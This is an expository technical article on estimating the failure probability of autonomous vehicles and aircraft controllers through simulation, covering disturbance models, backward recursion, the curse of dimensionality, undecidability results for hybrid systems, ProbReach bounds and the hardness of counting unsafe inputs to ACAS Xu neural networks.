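# Estimating the failure probability of autonomous systems by black-box simulation

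## What a failure probability is

The failure probability of an autonomous system is the chance that the system violates a stated safety requirement during a stated stretch of operation. Companies that build self-driving cars, aircraft collision-avoidance systems and similar machines want this number before release, partly so they can include it in the case they make to a regulator. Road tests are slow and expensive, and provoking near-collisions would endanger people, so engineers do much of the work in simulation. This field is called safety validation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) sets out its vocabulary, most of which can be explained with one small traffic scenario.

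### A car at a crosswalk

The scenario comes from *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019). A single car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian starts to cross. Later papers reuse it with small changes. In *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020), the car starts 35 metres from the crosswalk at 11.7 metres per second. The pedestrian starts 4 metres from the middle of the car's lane and walks at 1.5 metres per second, and the simulator advances in steps of 0.2 seconds. If nothing unusual happens, the car stops and the pedestrian gets across.

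The system under test is the car, including its sensors, software and controls. The environment is the road and the pedestrian. In this example, the car follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from traffic research that keeps a safe distance from whatever is ahead. Koren and colleagues adapted it to treat the closest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle in front. They acknowledge that this is not a safe design, because it ignores anyone who has not yet left the curb. Its collision rates therefore can't be used to estimate those of any commercial car.

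A disturbance is any random input that the evaluator can set. Here the evaluator sets six numbers at every time step: the pedestrian's acceleration, the error in the car's measurement of the pedestrian's position, and the error in its measurement of the pedestrian's velocity, each in two directions. The disturbance model is the probability distribution of these disturbances in real operation. Koren and colleagues used a normal distribution centred on zero, so the pedestrian holds course on average. The variance was 0.1 for the sensor errors, and 0.1 and 0.01 for the two directions of acceleration. A real pedestrian's movements could depend on where the car is or on whether the pedestrian is paying attention, but Koren and colleagues left that for later work.

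A run is one simulation from start to finish, and its trajectory is the full record of states, observations, actions and disturbances at every step. The safety requirement is that the car must not collide with the pedestrian, and any trajectory that violates it is a failure. Because the requirement involves both the car and the pedestrian, the evaluator has to examine the two together, as Corso and colleagues point out in their survey. The failure probability therefore depends on both, so the same car has a different failure probability among different pedestrians.

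### From trajectories to μ

How likely is a particular trajectory? Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, write its probability density as a product over time steps:

$$p(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} d(x_t \mid s_t)\; p(o_t \mid x_t, s_t)\; \pi(a_t \mid x_t, o_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid x_t, s_t, a_t)$$

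Here $\tau$ is the trajectory and $T$ is the number of steps. The first factor, $p(s_1)$, is the density of the starting state, which consists of the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian. Each step then contributes four factors. The disturbance model $d(x_t \mid s_t)$ gives the density of the disturbance $x_t$ in the current state $s_t$. The other three factors are, in order, the densities of the observation $o_t$ that the sensors produce, the action $a_t$ (how hard the car brakes) under the driving policy $\pi$, and the next state.

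In the crosswalk simulation, all the randomness is in the disturbances. Once the evaluator has fixed them, the measurements, the braking and the next positions are determined, so the likelihood of a trajectory from a given start is the likelihood of its disturbances. A 100-step trajectory has six disturbance values per step, or 600 in total.

The product also shows why failures can be so rare. A variance of 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.32 metres, so the chance of a position error above 1 metre in one given direction is about 0.0008 at any single step. One such error may do no harm, but five in a row could hide the pedestrian's true position for long enough to cause harm. If the errors are independent, the probability of such an error at each of five given successive steps is 0.0008⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

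The failure probability, written $\mu$, adds up the probability of all the failing trajectories:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{p(\tau)}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(\tau) \ge \gamma\}\big] = \int p(\tau)\,\mathbb{1}\{f(\tau) \ge \gamma\}\,d\tau$$

The function $f(\tau)$ scores how close a trajectory came to failure, and a trajectory counts as a failure when its score reaches the threshold $\gamma$. For the crosswalk, $f$ can be minus the smallest gap between car and pedestrian and $\gamma$ can be zero, so a run fails if the car touches the pedestrian. The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition inside the braces holds and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}_{p(\tau)}$ is the average over trajectories drawn from $p(\tau)$. The average of these ones and zeros is the share of ones, so μ is the long-run fraction of runs that fail.

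Delecki and colleagues estimated μ at 5.90 × 10⁻⁵, or about one run in 17,000, for their crosswalk problem, which has 100 steps with five disturbances per step. They simulated ten million random runs, so the estimate is based on about 590 collisions.

### Three choices behind the number

The failure probability μ depends on what we choose to count as a failure. Koren and colleagues counted every collision, and in two of their three starting set-ups the collision they found was the pedestrian's fault. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tried a narrower definition on the same scenario. They counted a collision only if the car had broken a formal set of driving rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, for more than a chosen fraction of the run. Under the broad definition, the car was not at fault in most of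 the collisions their search found; in one, the pedestrian walks into the side of the car as it drives past. Narrowing the definition removes trajectories from the failing set, so μ can only fall or stay the same.

Widening the definition has the opposite effect. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) simulated a commercial self-driving truck while another vehicle cut in ahead of it. One batch of 300 runs, deliberately biased towards dangerous scenarios, contained nine collisions. Four were unavoidable given the truck's brakes, and the planner could have prevented the other five. In 19 runs the truck came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. The same 300 runs therefore contain five, nine or 19 failures, depending on how the requirements define failure.

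μ also depends on the length of a run. Koren and colleagues tried 50, 75 and 100 steps and found that only 100 covered the whole encounter. A run that stops before the car and the pedestrian meet cannot end in a collision, so too short a simulation would give the same car a μ close to zero. Extra steps can only add chances to collide. At a crosswalk, the danger is confined to the few seconds when the two paths cross, so μ should level off after that. On a motorway, where something can go wrong at any moment, μ keeps rising with the length of the run, so a quoted μ means very little without that length.

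The disturbance model is probably the least visible of the three choices. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured error rate is 6% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 14% on a set of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, the rate is 9.3%. The classifier is the same in all three cases, and the rates differ only because the proportions of cats and dogs differ.

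Corso and Kochenderfer evaluated one car at the crosswalk under two disturbance models. When the position error had a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the likely failure their search found was that the pedestrian accelerates and reaches the car just as it passes. When they raised the position error to 1 metre and the velocity error from 0.5 to 1 metre per second, the failure also included a sensor error that made the car misjudge where the pedestrian was. The starting state also affects the likely failure. When Koren and colleagues moved the pedestrian's starting point from 2 metres to 4 metres from the centre of the lane, an almost ordinary walk across the road was enough to cause a collision.

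Assumptions about how errors persist can affect the failure probability even more than assumptions about their size. If errors are independent, the probability of five in a row above 1 metre is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, but if a fault makes the sensor repeat its error for five steps, the probability is that of a single bad reading, 0.0008. These probabilities differ by twelve orders of magnitude, even though both models use the same error distribution for each individual measurement.

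The model also doesn't have to describe an actual sensor. Warner and colleagues assumed the largest noise that a specification would permit instead of measuring the truck's sensors. This noise had a standard deviation along the road of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the other vehicle. They reason that a sensor that meets the specification should do as well or better. This is a sensible engineering choice, but it assumes that smaller errors never cause more collisions, and the resulting μ applies to a truck with the assumed noise rather than to the actual truck.

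### From a run to an hour of driving

Accident statistics are usually given per hour or per mile, whereas μ is a probability per run. Multiplying μ by the number of such runs in an hour of real operation gives an hourly rate. If a car meets a pedestrian at this kind of crosswalk twice an hour and μ = 5.9 × 10⁻⁵, the rate is 1.18 × 10⁻⁴ collisions per hour, or one in about 8,500 hours. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is one collision in about 212,000 miles.

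Converting by the duration of a run instead of the encounter rate gives a collision rate 180 times too high. If a run lasts 10 seconds, an hour holds 360 of them, and the result is one collision every 47 hours. That would be the rate for a car that does nothing except approach occupied crosswalks. The figure of two encounters an hour has to come from traffic data, not from crosswalk simulations. The resulting rate covers only crosswalk collisions, so a rate for the whole car also needs a μ and an encounter rate for every other situation it meets.

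Over long periods, the expected number of failures differs noticeably from the chance of at least one. In 10,000 hours the car has 20,000 encounters and an expected 1.18 collisions. If the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one collision is $1-(1-\mu)^{20000}$, or about 69%.

### Finding failures and measuring how often they happen

The survey by Corso and colleagues divides safety validation into three tasks. Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing sequence with the highest probability density under the disturbance model. Failure probability estimation computes μ. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division for ships' collision-avoidance software.

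An engineer with a bug to fix needs falsification, but it provides little information about how often failures occur. In a second scenario from Corso and Kochenderfer, for example, the car turns left across oncoming traffic. Their search found that the car usually crashes if the oncoming vehicle accelerates hard in each of the first two time steps. The disturbance model gives hard acceleration a probability of 0.001 per step, so the pattern has a probability of one in a million, and 96.8% of the runs that follow it end in a collision. This pattern alone therefore makes μ at least about 0.97 × 10⁻⁶, but μ could be a thousand times larger because the calculation leaves out every other way of crashing.

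Knowing the most likely failure is not enough to find the failure probability, μ. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) uses a toy system with a single disturbance, drawn from a standard normal distribution, that fails whenever the disturbance is above 5 or below −5. The most likely failures are at those two limits, where the density is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. To get μ, the density has to be integrated over both tails, which gives about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. A search that settles on the upper limit also misses the lower tail, which contributes half of μ. With 600 disturbances instead of one, nobody can see how many failing regions there are or how wide each one is.

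The success rate of a search for failures can be mistaken for a failure probability. In the truck simulations by Warner and colleagues, 2,000 random runs produced no collisions. They then used adaptive stress testing, in which a learning algorithm is rewarded for causing collisions with disturbances that are as likely as possible, and 94.6% of its 300 runs ended in a collision. While tuning the algorithm, they raised its penalty for a run without a collision from 500 to 10,000, and the collision rate in those trials rose from 45% to 96%. The truck's planner was the same throughout, so the percentage reflects how strongly the search favors collisions. It is evidence about μ only after correcting for how improbable the chosen disturbances were.

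However, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, observe that anyone who estimates μ by mapping the failing region also finds failures along the way and can pick out the most likely one. Estimation is the most demanding of the three tasks, and it is the one needed to check whether a system meets a numerical target. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the example of software under a contractual reliability requirement, where a list of bugs is not enough to determine whether the supplier has met the requirement.

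### What the evaluator can see

A system is a black box to an evaluator who can run it and observe its outputs but cannot reason from its internals, because they are unknown or too complex. Sitorus and colleagues also include systems whose suppliers hide the internals to protect proprietary information.

A system is a white box when the evaluator has a usable description of its internals, in equations or a formal modelling language. The evaluator can sometimes use this description to prove that no disturbance can cause a failure.

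Nobody can calculate μ exactly for a realistic vehicle, because the integral covers too many trajectories of too complicated a system and an evaluator usually has only black-box access. This raises the question of what an evaluator can know about μ, and on what grounds. The Stanford AI Lab listed a version of this question as an open problem in an introduction to these methods, namely how sure one can be that a system is safe when a search has found no failures.

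## Why the failure probability of a whole system cannot be computed exactly

Delecki and colleagues call the exact computation of μ intractable. They don't prove this, and "intractable" can mean several things. There may be no formula for μ. Calculating μ numerically may take time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Or the problem may be undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every system of a given kind, however long it runs. These obstacles are separate, and some systems have none of them.

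### Systems with exact answers

A finite Markov chain has a finite list of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Let $h_k(s)$ be the probability that the system fails within the next $k$ steps, given that it is now in state $s$. If $s$ is a failure state, $h_k(s)=1$. For every other state, $h_0(s)=0$ and

$$h_k(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,h_{k-1}(s')$$

where $P(s'\mid s)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in one step. This is the backward recursion. It begins at the end of the run, where no steps remain and the answer is obvious, and works back to the start. The failure probability μ is $h_T$ at the starting state.

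Suppose a car is always in one of three states: safe, close to another vehicle, or in a collision. From "safe" it moves to "close" with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays safe. From "close" it returns to "safe" with probability 0.8, stays close with probability 0.1 and collides with probability 0.1. The recursion gives these probabilities of a collision:

| Steps remaining | Starting from "safe" | Starting from "close" |
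|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.00209 | 0.1118 |
| 100 | 0.103 | 0.202 |

The entry for three steps from "safe" is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.11 = 0.00209. Listing every route to a collision gives the same total. The car can enter "close" at once and then collide (0.001), stay "safe" for one step first (0.00099), or stay "close" for one extra step (0.0001). For 100 steps, the list would cover about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences of states. The recursion takes at most 900 multiplications because it doesn't need to keep track of how the car reached its current state.

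Some systems with continuous states also have exact answers. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, the next state is $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+w_t$, where $A$ is a fixed matrix and $w_t$ is normally distributed noise with mean zero and covariance $W$. Sums of independent normal variables are normal, so from a known start $x_t$ is normal at every step. Its mean follows $m_{t+1}=Am_t$ and its covariance follows $\Sigma_{t+1}=A\Sigma_tA^{\top}+W$. If the system fails when some weighted sum of its state variables, $c^{\top}x_t$, reaches a limit $b$, the probability that it is over the limit at one fixed time $t$ is

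$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{b-c^{\top}m_t}{\sqrt{c^{\top}\Sigma_t c}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose a car starts in the middle of its lane and drifts sideways by a random amount at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. After 25 steps its position has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, so the chance that it is then more than 1 metre left of the middle is about 2.3%.

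But μ also includes cars that cross the 1-metre line earlier and drift back. The car avoids failure only if it is inside the line at all 25 steps, and these 25 positions depend on one another. With $y_t=c^{\top}x_t$, the formula becomes

$$\mu=1-\int_{-\infty}^{b}\!\cdots\int_{-\infty}^{b}p(y_1,\dots,y_T)\,dy_1\cdots dy_T$$

This integral over $T$ dimensions has no general closed formula. In this example, by symmetry, a car that has crossed the line is at least as likely to finish outside as inside, so μ is at most twice the 2.3% probability of finishing outside, or 4.6%. The actual value is about 3.4%.

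The missing formula is only a minor obstacle here. The car's only state variable is its sideways position, so a computer can divide the lane into narrow strips and run the backward recursion on them. This is much harder for systems with many state variables.

### Counting the dimensions

Delecki and colleagues use four test problems: the crosswalk, an inverted pendulum that random torques push off balance, an aircraft collision-avoidance system with one intruding aircraft, and a system that stops an F-16 fighter from flying into the ground. The F-16 model has six disturbances per step, which are errors in the measured orientation and angular velocity. A run lasts 200 steps, so one trajectory involves 1,200 random numbers.

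The most direct way to calculate μ is to integrate over all of these numbers on a grid. The table gives the number of cells with ten grid points per dimension, first for a grid over whole disturbance sequences and then for a grid over states, which the backward recursion uses.

| Problem | State variables | Disturbances per step | Steps | Cells over disturbance sequences | Cells over states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
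| Pendulum | 2 | 1 | 20 | 10²⁰ | 10² |
| Crosswalk | 8 | 5 | 100 | 10⁵⁰⁰ | 10⁸ |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 12 | 1 | 40 | 10⁴⁰ | 10¹² |
| F-16 | 13 | 6 | 200 | 10¹²⁰⁰ | 10¹³ |

No computer can evaluate 10¹²⁰⁰ cells. The recursion reduces the number of cells for the F-16 to 10¹³, because the recursion's grid doesn't grow with the length of the run. A data centre can store one number per cell, which would take about 80 terabytes.

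The recursion also needs the transition probabilities between cells, which take far more computation. There are 10²⁶ pairs of cells, although most of the probabilities are zero because an aircraft can't go far in one step. To find the others, an engineer could start the simulator in each cell and try every combination of ten values for each of the six disturbances. That makes a million simulated steps per cell and 10¹⁹ in total. At a million steps per second, this would take about 300,000 years on one processor. At the same speed, the ten million random runs that Delecki and colleagues used as their reference for this problem would take about 33 minutes.

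Ten points per dimension is also very coarse. The F-16 starts at 578 feet, so dividing its altitude range into ten equal cells makes each about 58 feet high. An aircraft that levels out at 50 feet shares a cell with one about to hit the ground. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) uses 101 points per dimension to explain this exponential growth, known as the curse of dimensionality. At that resolution, two state variables need 10,201 grid points, six need more than 10¹², and thirteen would need about 10²⁶.

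A grid also makes the calculation approximate. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) uses a grid even for linear systems and treats every state in a cell as if it were at the cell's centre, which is inaccurate wherever the transition probabilities vary much within a cell. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) bounds this error. An engineer who wants a certain probability of safety in the real, continuous system has to require a slightly higher probability on the grid, and the extra margin shrinks as the cells get smaller.

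The rarer the failure, the smaller this margin has to be. If the margin is proportional to the width of a cell, halving it for a system with 13 state variables takes 2¹³ = 8,192 times as many cells. A margin of 1% is no use when μ is below one in 10,000, and reducing it from 1% to one in a million would take 10⁵² times as many cells. An adaptive grid, with small cells only where they are needed, could need far fewer cells, but someone first has to find out where to put the small ones.

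Other methods avoid the grid. Approximate dynamic programming replaces the table of values with a function fitted to samples, which scales better but usually gives up the guarantee on the error. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) expresses the probability of staying safe through a backward recursion and looks for functions that are provably above or below the exact solution, which gives a bound on the probability instead of its value. Reachability analysis computes the states a system can reach. According to *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026), its classical methods give firm guarantees but, like grid methods, scale poorly with the number of state variables, and they are hard to apply when part of the system is learned.

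All these counts measure how much computation a method needs. They don't prove that the problem itself is hard, since a problem with 1,200 dimensions can have a one-line solution. Suppose a system fails when the sum of 1,200 independent standard normal disturbances exceeds 173.2. The sum is itself normal with a standard deviation of 34.64, so the threshold is five standard deviations above the mean and μ is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. No such shortcut is apparent from the F-16's equations, because each disturbance affects how the aircraft responds to the next.

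### Why some hybrid systems are undecidable

Undecidability is a stronger claim, because it rules out every possible algorithm. The known proofs concern hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches. The F-16's controller, for example, switches from rolling the wings level to pitching the aircraft up, while the aircraft moves continuously. A hybrid system has a finite set of modes, a rule for how the continuous variables change in each mode, and conditions for switching between modes. A switch can also reset some of the variables.

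A stochastic hybrid system adds randomness to a hybrid system. *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models* (Bouyer, Brihaye et al., 2020) studies a version that waits a random time in each mode, chooses at random among the available switches and may reset its variables at random. Between switches, the variables follow fixed rules.

It has been proved that no algorithm can calculate, for every such system, the probability that it ever reaches a given set of states. No algorithm can even guarantee an error smaller than one half. Answering 0.5 for every system is never off by more than one half, so no algorithm can do better than this in the worst case.

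The result holds even when the variables grow at constant whole-number rates, the switching conditions are linear comparisons, and the waiting times have common continuous distributions, such as the uniform and the exponential.

The proof converts a program for a two-counter machine into a hybrid system. A two-counter machine is a computer whose memory consists of two whole numbers, called counters. Its instructions can add one to a counter, subtract one, jump to a different instruction depending on whether a counter is zero, or halt. This machine can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever halts.

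Each instruction becomes a small group of modes. A counter becomes two pairs of moving variables. When the counter holds $n$, the gap within each pair is between $1/2^{n+1}$ and $1/2^n$. The gaps start at 5/8 and 7/8, both between 1/2 and 1, so the counter starts at 0.

Adding one means halving the gaps:

1. In each pair, the variable behind moves at speed 3 and the one ahead at speed 1. The one behind gains two units per unit of time, so it closes the gap of 5/8 after 5/16 of a time unit and the gap of 7/8 after 7/16.
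2. The switching conditions make the system wait until the smaller gap has closed and move on before the larger one does. The exact timing is random, but it always falls between 5/16 and 7/16.
3. Four spare variables record two elapsed times from this window, and these become the new gaps. Both are between 1/4 and 1/2, so the counter now holds 1.

Subtracting one doubles the gaps in much the same way. Four variables for each counter and four spare ones make twelve in total.

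The set of states to reach is the mode for the "halt" instruction. The hybrid system reaches this mode with probability 1 if the program halts and 0 if it runs forever. An algorithm that could approximate this probability with an error below one half for every program could therefore determine whether any program halts, which no algorithm can do.

One reason this result may matter less for a car or an aircraft is that the proof depends on extreme precision. Some earlier undecidability proofs relied on perfect timing, which no physical system has. Bouyer and colleagues deliberately built theirs to work with random timing, but the gaps still become extremely small, less than 10⁻¹⁵ when a counter holds 50. Noise of a fixed size on every variable at every step would soon wipe out the information in these gaps, and their model has no such noise. A vehicle with ordinary sensor errors is therefore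 quite different from the systems in the proof.

The theorem is also about whether a system *ever* reaches a state, while μ covers a run of fixed length. One can find out whether a program halts within 200 instructions by running it for 200 instructions. The theorem therefore doesn't show that μ is undecidable.

Bouyer and colleagues also identified a class of hybrid systems for which an algorithm can approximate the probability of reaching the target. In these systems, every loop of modes contains a switch that redraws all the continuous variables without regard to their previous values. With probability 1, such a system eventually reaches either the target or a state from which it cannot reach the target. The algorithm calculates the probability of each outcome within $n$ steps, provided that it can calculate these $n$-step probabilities accurately. The probability of having reached the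 target is a lower bound on the answer, and one minus the probability of having reached a state that rules the target out is an upper bound. The bounds converge as $n$ grows. Vehicles rarely fit this description, since a car starts braking at the speed it was already travelling.

### Enclosing the probability with ProbReach

Even when the number of switches is limited, simple exact questions about a hybrid system can be undecidable if its equations contain functions such as sines, as the equations of real machines do. One reason is that a trajectory may only just touch the unsafe region, the set of states that counts as failure, and a calculation with finite precision may never distinguish this from a near miss.

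Shmarov and Zuliani's program ProbReach (2014) avoids this problem by slightly enlarging the unsafe region. They call the relaxed problem delta-reachability, after the size δ of the enlargement. For any set of starting conditions, a solver reports either that the system definitely stays out of the unsafe region or that it may enter the enlarged one. The first answer is always correct, but the second can be a false alarm.

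One test case is a thermostat. The temperature starts at a random value, normally distributed with mean 30 and standard deviation 1, and falls until it reaches 18. The heating then comes on and stays on until the temperature reaches 22. An outcome counts as "unsafe" if the heating is on and the temperature is between 19.9 and 20.1 at time 0.6, a criterion chosen arbitrarily for the test. This case is simple enough to solve by hand. Only starting temperatures between about 27.06 and 27.61 lead to that outcome, and their total probability is about 0.00668.

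ProbReach solves it without the formula. It starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, and divides the possible starting temperatures into intervals. If no temperature in an interval can lead to the unsafe outcome, it subtracts the interval's probability from the upper bound. If every temperature in the interval must lead to that outcome, it adds the probability to the lower bound. If the solver can't establish either, ProbReach splits the interval in half and checks each half. After 71 seconds of processor time, it had narrowed the probability to between 0.0066784445 and 0.0066784456.

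Both ends of the interval are proved from a model of the system, so they are guaranteed bounds with no sampling error. They also apply to the original unsafe region, because ProbReach changes a bound only after a definite answer. An engineer can stop ProbReach at any time and still have a correct interval, though a wider one than a longer run would give.

ProbReach also handles rare events. In a version of the thermostat with four modes, it bounded a probability between 9.43 × 10⁻⁸ and 9.52 × 10⁻⁸ in 268 seconds. Shmarov and Zuliani compared this with 230 billion random runs, which took 33,015 seconds and established only that the probability was below about 5.1 × 10⁻⁶. The comparison is somewhat unfair to simulation, because their statistical formula does not account for how rare the event is. About 21,700 of those runs produced the event, which is enough to estimate its probability to within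 about 1 or 2%. ProbReach was still more than 100 times faster, and its bounds are guaranteed to contain the true probability.

The main restriction on Shmarov and Zuliani's algorithm is the kind of randomness it accepts. In *Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems with continuous nondeterministic and probabilistic parameters* (2014), which sets out the theory, all random quantities take their values at the start of a run and keep them until the end. Shmarov and Zuliani proved that if these quantities are continuous and everything else about the system is known, the algorithm can make the interval containing the failure probability as narrow as the user likes. They left state-dependent random switches and continuously acting noise to later work.

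An engineer could in principle get around this by drawing all the F-16's disturbances in advance and treating them as 1,200 starting values, but the computation required would again grow exponentially. With $l$ random quantities, ProbReach works with $l$-dimensional boxes and splits each unresolved box into $2^l$ smaller ones. For 1,200 quantities, splitting a single box would produce about 10³⁶¹ boxes.

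Even one random quantity can take a lot of computation when the equations are complicated. Shmarov and Zuliani tested a model of insulin and glucose in a diabetic patient, with eight differential equations and one random starting value. Enclosing the probability in an interval narrower than 10⁻⁴ took about 3.5 million seconds of processor time, or 40 days on a single core. A simple car-collision model was much easier, and ProbReach took 1,869 seconds on 24 cores to bound the probability of a collision between 0.5063 and 0.5073.

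The theory also covers quantities with a known range but no known distribution, as is often the case in disturbance models. The algorithm then computes an interval containing every probability that the range allows, so the interval may stay wide. In a model of human starvation, adding one such quantity widened the interval from about 0.0007 to 0.0042.

More recent tools accept other kinds of randomness, but they are still difficult to compare. *ARCH-COMP25 Stochastic Models* (Abate and colleagues, 2025), the report of a friendly competition between tools for verifying stochastic systems, introduced simplified test problems because some of the tools could not be compared directly before.

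### Worst cases and particular systems

Undecidability is a property of a class of systems, meaning that no single algorithm works for every member. Many members can still be easy to solve. For example, if a program halts after three instructions, following the corresponding hybrid system for those three instructions shows that its failure probability is 1.

The same caution applies to results about computing time. Shmarov and Zuliani showed that, for well-behaved differential equations, the problem their algorithm solves is PSPACE-complete. Such problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, and every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case. Individual problems in this class can still be solved quickly, as the thermostat was in 71 seconds.

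The F-16 problem can fairly be called intractable in practice, but its intractability has not been proved. The grid calculations show that some standard methods require far too much computation. Someone could still find a structure in the F-16's equations that makes the calculation manageable, for instance by showing that some of the 13 state variables hardly affect whether the aircraft hits the ground. A driving system that contains a neural network adds a counting problem that is itself hard, although the network's weights at least describe that component exactly.

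## Exact counts and guaranteed bounds for a neural network on its own

The most favourable case for an exact calculation is one neural network, with known weights, making one decision. The usual test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that consists of 45 small networks. Each network takes five numbers describing an encounter with another aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, one of which is "clear of conflict". The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons between its input and output. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values it receives and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU.

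Researchers test a network against a property that its output should satisfy for every input in a box, which sets a range for each input number. One property, φ₂, covers encounters in which the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft. In these encounters, the network should never give "clear of conflict" the highest score, which marks the worst of the five options. An input that breaks the property is unsafe, and the share of unsafe inputs in the box is the violation rate. If all inputs in the box are equally likely, the violation rate is the failure probability of this one decision.

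### Why counting unsafe inputs is hard

Finding out whether a network has any unsafe input in a given box is NP-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

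The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are. The hardest of these, called #P-complete, are at least as hard as NP-complete problems, because counting the solutions also settles whether there are any. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete.

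Their proof turns logical formulas into networks. The formulas consist of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and a formula is true if all its clauses are. Counting the assignments of true and false that make such a formula true is a known #P-complete problem. In the network, 1 stands for true and 0 for false, so "not A" becomes $1-A$. A clause with three terms $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ becomes

$$y=1-\max(0,\;1-(q_1+q_2+q_3))$$

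which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The last neuron adds up the clauses. With $n$ clauses its output is $n$ exactly when the whole formula is true, and the property declares that output unsafe.

In the formula "(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C)", the first clause fails only when all three variables are false, and the second only when A and C are true and B is false. The other six of the eight assignments make the formula true and the network output 2, so the network has six unsafe inputs and a violation rate of 75%. Because each assignment that makes the formula true matches exactly one unsafe input, a fast way to count unsafe inputs would also count those assignments quickly.

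The proof restricts each input to 0 or 1. Without that restriction the match no longer holds, because setting A, B and C to 0.5 also gives an output of 2. Marzari and colleagues argue that treating inputs as discrete loses nothing in practice, because a computer stores every number with a limited number of digits.

### Approximate counts

An approximate count may or may not be easier, depending on how we measure the error. Suppose an algorithm guarantees a relative error of at most ε, where ε is less than 1. If the true count is $C$, its estimate $\hat{C}$ satisfies

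$$(1-\varepsilon)\,C\;\le\;\hat{C}\;\le\;(1+\varepsilon)\,C$$

The estimate has to be zero if $C$ is zero and positive if $C$ is at least 1, so it shows whether the network has any unsafe input, which is the NP-complete question from before. Estimation within any fixed relative error is therefore NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even if the allowed error is 99%. Randomness is unlikely to help, because a fast randomised algorithm that usually stayed within the allowed error would usually solve NP-complete problems too.

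A fixed absolute error is much easier to achieve. About 26,500 random samples are enough to estimate a violation rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, however many inputs the network has. But if the true rate is one in a billion, an estimate of zero is within one percentage point of it, so this margin of error is too large for checking a strict safety target.

### Counting by cutting up the box

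Marzari and colleagues also give an algorithm for the exact count. It uses a verifier, a program that can prove whether a box contains an input of a given kind.

1. Ask the verifier whether the box contains an unsafe input. If it doesn't, the box adds nothing to the count.
2. Ask whether the box contains a safe input. If it doesn't, count every input in the box as unsafe.
3. If the box contains both kinds, cut it in half and repeat the procedure on each half.

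In the worked example, a tiny network has two inputs between 0 and 1, each rounded to two decimal places. That makes 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible input pairs, of which 8,951, or 87.7%, are unsafe.

Rounding inputs to a grid allows the algorithm to finish. Where the border between safe and unsafe inputs runs diagonally, some boxes will straddle it however small they are, so the algorithm keeps cutting them until each contains a single grid point. The work therefore depends largely on how many grid cells the border crosses. With 1,000 cells along each side, the border crosses roughly 1,000 cells in two dimensions and could cross 10¹² in five.

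The running times also rise steeply. The first seven networks below are random, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, and the last is from ACAS Xu.

| Inputs | Exact violation rate | Time for exact count | CountingProVe interval | Time for interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.78% | 234 min | 19.7–22.6% | 42 min |
| 2 | 55.22% | 196 min | 54.13–57.5% | 34 min |
| 2 | 68.05% | 210 min | 66.21–69.1% | 45 min |
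| 5 | none in 24 hours | – | 8.42–13.2% | 122 min |
| 5 | none in 24 hours | – | 48.59–52.22% | 124 min |
| 5 | none in 24 hours | – | 91.73–96.23% | 121 min |
| 10 | none in 24 hours | – | 74.25–77.23% | 300 min |
| 5 (ACAS Xu 2,7) | none in 24 hours | – | 2.35–5.22% | 240 min |

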